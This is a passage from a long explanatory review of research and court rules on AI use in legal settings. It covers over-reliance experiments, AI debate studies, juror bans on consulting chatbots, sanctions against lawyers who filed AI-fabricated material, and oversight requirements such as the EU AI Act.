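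Other decisions required more judgement. A student had to decide whether a sworn statement came from somebody with personal knowledge of the company's records, or whether a series of sales documents proved who owned the debt. Worledge and colleagues note that the ownership question required substantial reasoning after the student had found the documents, which may be why the tool saved less time there. They suggest building assistants for tasks where checking an answer takes a person less time than producing one.

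The trial didn't include laypeople, so the division between these tasks is only a reasonable guess. The students were also new to debt cases, while court staff may have reviewed hundreds. Staff might spot mistakes that the students missed, but they have less than half as much time per case, and months of mostly correct recommendations could make them less careful.

### What happens when the AI shows less?

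Experiments by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested separately the features that the Default Assistant combines. In a non-legal task, people recruited online decided whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, with help from an AI that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them, gave a judgement and stated its confidence.

Ten groups, averaging about 72 people each, saw different parts of this output or none of it. The main results cover 280 sentences for which the AI had low confidence. Its judgement was right only about 60% of the time, so people had good reason to question it.

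People who saw only search results and quotations did best overall. On sentences the AI had judged correctly, they were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people with no help. On sentences it had misjudged, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the evidence did no detectable harm.

Showing people the AI's reasoning and judgement raised their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right. But when it was wrong, people who saw both did significantly worse than people with no help. Showing a judgement with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. A judgement on its own did no clear harm, which suggests that reasons and scores made wrong answers more convincing.

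The Default Assistant uses nearly the same combination that caused over-reliance here, but its recommendations were right about 93% of the time, so following it too readily did much less harm. On harder questions, where the AI is often wrong, a court using a similar tool might do better to show readers the highlighted passages first and the recommendation only after they have decided.

Confidence scores were more useful for choosing which answers people should check. The AI alone was 87.7% accurate on the full set of 1,918 sentences. When Jain and colleagues kept the AI's high-confidence answers and used a majority vote of human raters for the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters had quotations.

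The benefit of evidence didn't last into a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice. Average unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, quotations no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences, and showing the AI's full output made people less accurate. A juror who decides one case would always be a beginner, so the earlier results may be the better guide for jurors and the later ones for court staff.

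### Explanations to the person who loses

Explanations can also be meant to help people accept a decision. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes a study by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine losing a court case decided with help from AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and some got no explanation.

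| Average on a seven-point scale | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable (cognitive trust) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process (affective trust) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached the result) |

The explanations worked mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. This feeling accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Explanations benefit people who lose in court, since they have to live with the result and many want to know what happened.

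But the study doesn't show whether the explanations helped anyone recognise a wrong decision. Trust and the intention to appeal can change in the same way whether people understood the decision or were merely reassured. In the invented example below, 100 people lose their cases and 20 of them should have won.

| People who appeal | Correctly decided (80 people) | Wrongly decided (20 people) | Total |
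|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Explanation that only reassures | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Explanation that reveals mistakes | 24 | 16 | 40 |

Both explanations reduce appeals from 50 to 40. With the reassuring one, two more people who should have won give up, while with the other, six more of them appeal. A study could tell the two explanations apart only if it included some wrong decisions and compared the intention to appeal in each group.

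*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* similarly distinguishes two reasons for letting people contest a decision. Doing so can correct errors, and it also respects the dignity of the person affected. The Irish researchers' results are about fairness and respect, so a court would be wrong to use them as evidence of accuracy.

How easily people can question an output also depends on what its explanation contains. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2025) argues that current explanations mostly describe how a system works, while people affected by its decisions also need to know what justifies the outcome. For example, a defendant who is told "the system compared your case with 400 others" has little to dispute. If the explanation is "your sentence is longer because you used a weapon", the defendant can deny using one or ask a lawyer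 whether the law supports the longer sentence.

### Two AIs on opposite sides

Trials help laypeople question experts by letting each side attack the other's case. AI researchers have tried a similar method called debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. They usually compare debate with a single AI that argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on 68 people judging claims about COVID-19. Half of the participants held mainstream views and half were sceptical. Two copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, debated using sources that the researchers had supplied, and participants could question them over three rounds. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% afterwards. With a single AI adviser, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

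When a single adviser argued for the wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one, that person ended up wrong about half the time. People were less likely to abandon a right answer when an opponent pointed out the flaws in the adviser's argument.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to single advisers, though, because the researchers made theirs argue for the wrong answer about half the time. The published results imply that people ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth, and 37% when it didn't. If an adviser is right with probability q and people respond in the same way, their accuracy will be

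0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

This equals the 70.1% from the debates when q is about 0.70. An adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would have helped these people more than a debate did. Debate is more useful when nobody knows how good the adviser is, or when the adviser belongs to someone who wants to win.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used newer AI debaters and little-known facts about science and technology. For example, participants had to decide whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported research. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

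Even after that improvement, accuracy was only 57.6%, and guessing would give 50%. The percentages imply that the debate group had about 92 people, too few to be sure that 57.6% is better than guessing. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but these people were still unreliable judges of the facts.

Carro and colleagues also tested something closer to a jury. Groups of two to four people read a debate, gave their own answers and then discussed the question for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Simply combining people's answers in a vote weighted by confidence gave 65.3%. The discussions may have been too short to help, but these results suggest that jurors won't necessarily talk each other out of an AI's mistakes.

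In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, one group saw two complete AI outputs, one arguing that the sentence being checked was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This avoided over-reliance but didn't make people more accurate than they were without help, and they did significantly worse than people who saw only search results and quotations. For facts that people can look up, a good source may be more useful than two arguments.

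### How close is this to a trial?

These debates resemble a trial because each side must answer the other in front of someone without special knowledge. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, that person could also ask questions, as jurors in Arizona can. But participants judged a single claim with a known answer, whereas jurors have to combine many pieces of evidence, apply the judge's instructions and decide whether the case meets the required standard of proof. They also see human witnesses, who can face punishment for lying under oath.

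The AIs in each debate were also equally skilled, because they were copies of the same model. In court, one side might have a better system or a better lawyer. The Irish researchers Oisin Suttle and David Lillis studied this risk using an AI judge. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*, they had AI advocates argue real appeals from Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States in which at least one judge had dissented. They were testing whether the AI judge favoured some advocates regardless of the merits. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports that an AI judge could be talked into a verdict, "sometimes to a striking degree". Human jurors may respond differently, but debate is a poor check if the more skilful side can win with the weaker case.

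Debate does have one advantage over links and explanations, because an opponent can mention a controlling case that the other side left out. Highlighting only helps readers check the sources they already have. None of these experiments tested whether an AI opponent would find a missing case, or whether a layperson would understand why it mattered.

### What laypeople have tried in legal tasks

| Feature | Laypeople in legal or police tasks | Laypeople in other tasks |
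|---|---|---|
| Quotations or links to sources | No published test found | Improved fact-checking until people had more practice |
| Reasons or explanations | Raised reliance on an accurate model for jail terms, but didn't improve reliance in the police patrol study | Increased over-reliance when shown with a judgement |
| Stated accuracy or confidence | People made little use of a reoffending tool they knew was right 68% of the time | Confidence shown with a judgement increased over-reliance |
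| Opposing arguments | Changed opinions on parole and insanity, but the cases had no right answer | Helped in two experiments, had no clear effect in another |

Researchers seem not to have tried the most promising feature on laypeople in a legal task. Williams likewise found no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of legal writing by AI. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of what happened to individuals in the UK after AI helped to triage, advise on or decide their cases. Evaluators mostly asked the people who operated the tools whether they were satisfied and how much time they had saved.

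Debt cases would be a good place to start, because the Default Assistant already breaks a difficult legal question into smaller ones that a person can check against a page. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court. The tool's highlighted passages might also help defendants, who could recognise a wrong balance or an old address more easily than a lawyer could.

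## What may jurors and professionals do with AI in court, and who must check it?

American jurors may not consult AI about the case they are deciding. Lawyers, judges and people who represent themselves generally may, as long as they check what it produces. These rules mostly depend on a person's role in the trial, even though they seem to match P191's intuition that the software should be reserved for those who can question it. For example, a lawyer who serves on a jury faces the same ban as every other juror, and somebody without a lawyer often has the same duty to check as a lawyer does.

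### The ban on outside research

The ban on jurors doing their own research is much older than chatbots. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 101. Cautionary Admonitions*, a standard warning to jurors in criminal trials, cites court decisions from the 1980s against independent research. The federal judiciary wrote model wording about phones and the internet in 2009 and later revised it in the Judicial Conference's *Proposed Model Jury Instructions* (2020).

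Federal appeals courts also publish instructions that trial judges can adapt. The Ninth Circuit's *Conduct of the Jury*, last updated in August 2026, doesn't mention AI, but it forbids jurors to do any research, whether in dictionaries, on the internet or in other reference materials. The Third Circuit's *General Instructions for Civil Cases* (2026) forbids jurors to use "any other electronic tools" to get information about the case "or to help you decide the case".

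Those last few words matter because a juror who types their own notes into a chatbot and asks which side has the stronger case may not think of this as research, since they aren't looking anything up. The Third Circuit's wording clearly covers this use. The Ninth Circuit's is less clear, although it also bans communicating with anyone about the case.

In early 2026, California was considering adding a sentence to its civil jury instructions that began "Do not use online tools". The California Lawyers Association (2026) suggested adding "applications", since an app can also work offline. National Law Review advises trial lawyers to request an instruction that prohibits generative AI by name. Its reasoning is that jurors know a Wikipedia article is informal, but a chatbot's answer about negligence sounds like law, even if it draws on the wrong state's law.

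### When a juror asks a chatbot

In June 2026, a court in Georgia was choosing a jury for the trial of a woman accused of murdering her husband. Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026) reports that a prospective juror asked ChatGPT about the case and shared the findings with other prospective jurors. The judge held that person in contempt, released the whole group and rescheduled the trial for November.

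The judge heard about this from the court clerk after the prospective juror had talked. Someone who kept quiet might never have been caught. According to National Law Review, there were no known reports as of June 2026 of a civil verdict being overturned because a juror had used AI, but some cases had probably gone undetected. Even when a court suspects misuse, it has to work out which chatbot the juror used, what the juror asked, what the chatbot answered and whether the answer affected the verdict.

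NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, explains that under the Supreme Court decision *Remmer*, courts presume that a private communication with a juror about the case was harmful. Whether this applies to a chatbot's answer may depend on whether the answer counts as a communication or is more like a page in a dictionary. If the presumption applies, the side defending the verdict has to show that the answer did no harm, which would be difficult if the juror had deleted the conversation.

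### Why an accurate chatbot would still break the rules

The Ninth Circuit's instruction explains the ban to jurors on two grounds, because outside information may be inaccurate, incomplete or misleading and because the trial process hasn't tested it. Better AI would weaken only the first reason. In a criminal trial in January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota (2026) told jurors that the parties have a right to a decision based only on evidence they know about.

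Suppose a juror asks a chatbot how long a drug stays in the blood and gets the correct answer for a healthy adult. The defendant has a liver disease that keeps the drug in the blood longer. A doctor could have explained this in court, but nobody called one because nobody knew the jury was considering the question. Even if a pharmacist on the jury verified the chatbot's answer, that would not help the defence.

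Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* warns that a judge who gets information, analysis or advice from AI may rely on material that the parties have had no chance to rebut. Unlike a juror who has secretly consulted a chatbot, a judge can fix this problem by showing the parties the material and asking for their comments.

Chakravarti, a professor of government at Wesleyan University who studies juries, argues for keeping AI out of the jury room for a different reason, which is that jurors must feel the weight of knowing that a guilty verdict may inflict pain on an innocent person. An AI system deals with how much uncertainty there is, while jurors have to consider what kind it is, such as whether a doubt calls for more discussion or means that the evidence isn't good enough.

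Chakravarti draws on the legal scholar James Whitman, who traced "reasonable doubt" back to medieval Christians who were afraid to judge others because they believed judgment belonged to God. Whitman suggested that a unanimous verdict comforted jurors by dividing the moral responsibility among twelve people. For Chakravarti, a jury's decision shows that people are willing to be accountable for a punishment. Jurors who adopt a machine's conclusion avoid the accountability that makes the verdict legitimate.

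Part of this argument is about what AI can't do, such as weighing outcomes in light of experience and shared ideals, and more capable systems could undermine that part. The point about responsibility doesn't depend on how capable AI is, but it would be hard to explain to an innocent defendant whom an accurate tool could have saved from prison. The same point applies to a judge who passes sentence, so it can't fully explain why judges may use AI and jurors may not. It is also a weak objection to software that only finds a page in the trial transcript.

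### Lawyers answer for what they sign

Courts have made the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for checking it. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) amended its rules, effective 15 June. According to ABA Journal's *Florida Supreme Court issues new AI rules for lawyers*, anyone who signs a filing, including people representing themselves, must now ensure that the legal authorities in it exist and are accurately cited.

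Since 1 June, New York has had a similar model rule that individual judges can choose to adopt. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, explains that users must understand a tool's capabilities and limitations, review AI-assisted filings carefully and independently ensure that nothing in them is fabricated. By signing a filing, users certify that they have done so, and they risk sanctions if they haven't.

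The American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion is more flexible. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. This is close to the calculation described earlier, in which a sensible user checks a good tool less than a bad one. In England and Wales, the High Court warned in June 2025 that lawyers who use AI for research must check its output against authoritative sources, and that those who put false material before a court could face contempt proceedings.

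Expertise is little help to a lawyer who doesn't check AI output, as a recent New Mexico case shows. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) describes an appeal brief that contained testimony from four people who were never witnesses, plus false testimony attributed to real people. The lawyer, Stephen Aarons, admitted he hadn't verified the facts or the law before signing it. The court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the disciplinary board.

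A Ukrainian news report, 24tv.ua's *Адвоката покарали за використання фальшивих свідчень від ChatGPT*, adds that Aarons had practised criminal law for over 40 years and that his client was serving a life sentence for murder. Aarons had uploaded the trial transcript, which he considered accurate enough, to ChatGPT himself, so he could have searched it for the witnesses' names. He told the court he had assumed the summary would be flawless. One of the judges replied that even her 13-year-old nephew knew chatbots could be wrong.

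Aarons pointed out that he had misdescribed real cases, not cited invented ones. The same judge saw no significant difference, since a lawyer misleads the court either way. Florida's new wording covers whether authorities exist and are accurately cited, which a hurried lawyer might take to mean only names and page numbers. The New Mexico court clearly expected lawyers to check what a case decided as well.

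Fines are often modest. In July 2025, two lawyers for the chief executive of MyPillow were fined $3,000 each for a filing with more than two dozen mistakes, including invented cases (Connecticut Public's *A recent high-profile case of AI hallucination serves as a stark warning* (2025)). For Aarons, the fine probably mattered less than being barred from appearing before the state's highest court until the disciplinary investigation is over.

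Courts also rely on each side to catch the other's errors, which works less well if both use AI carelessly. Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that a judge removed lawyers in June 2026 after finding that both sides had used AI to argue.

Some uses of AI leave no time to check its output. During a hearing in Illinois, a lawyer typed each of Judge Nancy Rosenstengel's questions into a chatbot on his phone and read out the replies. *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the judge's finding that there was "no sign that he paused to assess" whether the output was accurate. He carried on after she told him to argue the case himself. She didn't sanction him, but at the end of November she banned lawyers and people representing themselves from using AI while presenting an argument or during a trial.

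### Judges may get help with the writing

Williams summarises the ethics recommendations in the annual report of the Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts (2026) as allowing judges in New York to delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment. Judges should also validate any output independently before they rely on it. New York's interim policy for judges and court staff goes further and treats general-purpose chatbots as unsuitable for legal research and writing. A lawyer may therefore research a brief with ChatGPT and check the results, but the policy discourages the judge who reads the brief from doing the same. This difference makes sense because a brief has an opponent who can challenge it, while a ruling takes effect without one.

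Other American guidance is shorter. Nevada Courts' *Artificial Intelligence Guide* advises users to always double-check AI content and never let it replace human judgment. Bloomberg Law's *California State Courts Given Model Policy for Generative AI Use* (2025) reports similar advice to review AI content for accuracy. At the time, 38 of the state's courts were using generative AI or planning to. Neither piece of advice helps a judge decide how much checking is enough.

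The 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales is more specific. It describes AI tools as a poor way to find new information that a judge can't verify independently, but potentially useful as a reminder of material the judge would recognise as correct. This distinction puts the black box rationale into practice. It sensibly depends on whether a judge can check the answer to each question, rather than on the judge's profession, because a family judge may recognise a wrong answer about child custody and miss one about patents. Judges remain personally responsible for whatever they issue in their own name.

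The European Union regulates the software as well as its users. Its AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case, with exceptions for narrow preparatory tasks. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias, and to disregard or override that output. A court that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

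The Act's strictest rules don't cover a tool that a law firm uses for its own research, so they protect against errors by judges but not by lawyers. Gultekin-Várkonyi fears that some of the Act's guarantees, including Article 14, will remain a formality. Awareness of a bias is also a weak remedy for it, since most people who fail to check a chatbot have heard that chatbots make mistakes.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. Whether a court must comply yet depends on the outcome of that proposal.

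### Checking AI evidence before jurors see it

Jurors can also encounter AI output as evidence, which under American law the judge checks first. When an expert witness testifies in a federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the judge to decide whether the opinion is based on enough facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. But if a party offers a program's output without an expert, this screening might not happen.

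Proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, was meant to close that gap. Under it, a judge could admit machine-generated evidence without an expert only if the evidence met the same requirements as an expert's testimony. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments. If a party wanted to show jurors a program's estimate of a car's speed from doorbell camera video, the judge would first have to find it more likely than not that the video was good enough, that the method was reliable and that it worked on footage of this kind.

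Public comment on proposed Rule 707 closed in February 2026. A new rule of evidence also needs Supreme Court approval and a period in which Congress can block it, so Rule 707 couldn't take effect before December 2027, if it is adopted at all. Until then, judges must use the existing rules.

The proposal would protect jurors from some unreliable evidence, but it assumes that judges can recognise such evidence. Williams mentions a New York judge who improvised experiments on an AI tool's reliability while deciding a dispute. A judge without time to run such tests may have to rely solely on what each side's lawyers say about the tool.

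### Do the rules follow the ability to check?

| Person | Can they check a legal answer? | May they use AI? | Who can challenge the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror | Rarely | No | Only other jurors, if they hear about it |
| Lawyer serving as a juror | Often | No | Only other jurors, if they hear about it |
| Lawyer filing a brief | Usually | Yes, after checking | The opponent and the judge |
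| Person without a lawyer filing a brief | Rarely | Yes, after checking | The opponent and the judge |
| Lawyer arguing before Judge Rosenstengel | Not in the time available | No | The opponent and the judge |
| Judge drafting a ruling | Usually | Yes, within limits | Often nobody until an appeal |

The last column explains the second and fourth rows better than the ability to check does. If the rules followed that ability, the second row would be a yes and the fourth a no. Instead, the rules generally allow people to use AI when the other side can challenge the result, and forbid it when the result stays hidden. Judges are a partial exception, but they usually have to give reasons that a higher court can examine, and the guidance for judges is stricter in places than the rules for lawyers.

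The English guidance for judges and the European requirement for competent overseers are based on the ability to check AI output, which is also a good reason for Judge Rosenstengel's ban. The ban on juror research, however, would make sense even if every juror had a law degree.

### A duty to check, without evidence about what to check

Williams argues that requiring verification does not solve the problem of unreliable AI, because lawyers still lack the evidence they need to decide how much to check. Courts and bar associations have imposed the duty anyway and left users to produce that evidence.

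Legal aid organisations are advised to measure error rates themselves. Court technology experts tell courts to find existing tests or run their own. Lawyers may consult specialists, but Williams argues that specialists have no settled body of evidence either. A firm that tries a tool on a few of its own documents learns something, but it rarely publishes the result, so the next firm has to start again.

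One area of legal technology with good evidence is software that sorts large collections of documents by whether they are relevant to a lawsuit. American courts have accepted it for over a decade. Its performance is easier to measure because the collection is fixed, lawyers can label a sample by hand at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate, such as the share of relevant documents found. Williams thinks AI-written documents lack all three advantages because each draft is unique, checking it can take as long as writing it, and a single invented case may be unacceptable however good the average is.

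This is convincing for a whole brief but less so for its parts. The Princeton researchers calculated an error rate per citation, and the Los Angeles trial measured accuracy for each legal requirement. Both divided the work into small questions with answers that someone could look up. Williams's own proposals include lists of narrow legal tasks and shared tests for them, so the evidence is missing partly because few people have collected it.

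Collecting evidence of how reliable an AI tool is will be hardest for people without a lawyer. They sign the same certification as a lawyer where a judge has adopted New York's model rule, and they face sanctions too. A large firm might produce hundreds of AI-assisted documents a month and could learn where its tool fails, while someone with one lawsuit might file ten. Even if that person could somehow confirm that all ten were free of errors, the tool's true error rate could still be as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence).

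### The case for helping laypeople

Barring people from using AI unless they can check it may exclude those with the most to gain. Williams cites a finding that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems. The National Center for State Courts' *Artificial Intelligence* notes that generative AI could help people without lawyers find their way through the courts, though it won't close the gap between what people need and what they get. Kristen Sonday is more optimistic, writing in the center's *Trends in State Courts 2025* that early projects are already closing gaps in access to justice. Sonday runs Paladin, a company in this field, and may be inclined to see the benefits.

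P191 and the optimists could both be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a layperson without a lawyer gets 40 out of 100 procedural questions right alone, and 80 by accepting everything a chatbot says. A lawyer gets 90 right alone, and 95 by using a chatbot and checking its answers carefully. The lawyer's answers are far more trustworthy, but the layperson gains 40 correct answers and the lawyer only five. Banning unchecked use would raise the layperson's wrong answers from 20 to 60.

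This calculation leaves out everyone else in the case, including an opponent who may have to pay a lawyer to answer a motion that should never have been filed. Wilkins also mentions three Florida judges who warned in September that AI was producing a flood of filings that are hard to navigate. AI can also be the wrong kind of help, as when a woman without a lawyer tried to use ChatGPT in a deposition, where lawyers question a witness under oath to learn what the witness knows. The judge dismissed her discrimination case against Delta Air Lines in April 2026, though for her repeated failure to hand over evidence and obey orders, according to eDiscovery Today's *Case Where Plaintiff Tried to Use ChatGPT in a Deposition is Dismissed* (2026).

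Jurors might benefit from AI help too, as the South African respondent in Inie's survey thought. The reasons for the research ban don't exclude every form of help. Under one option in the Third Circuit's instructions, jurors may write down questions for a witness. The judge discusses each question with the lawyers out of the jury's hearing and asks it only if the rules of evidence allow it. A court could handle a juror's question to an AI the same way, letting both sides see the question and the answer and object or respond. That would meet the concern about untested information. It would satisfy Chakravarti only if jurors asked questions such as what a word in the contract meant or where the transcript mentioned a knife, and didn't ask whether the defendant was guilty.
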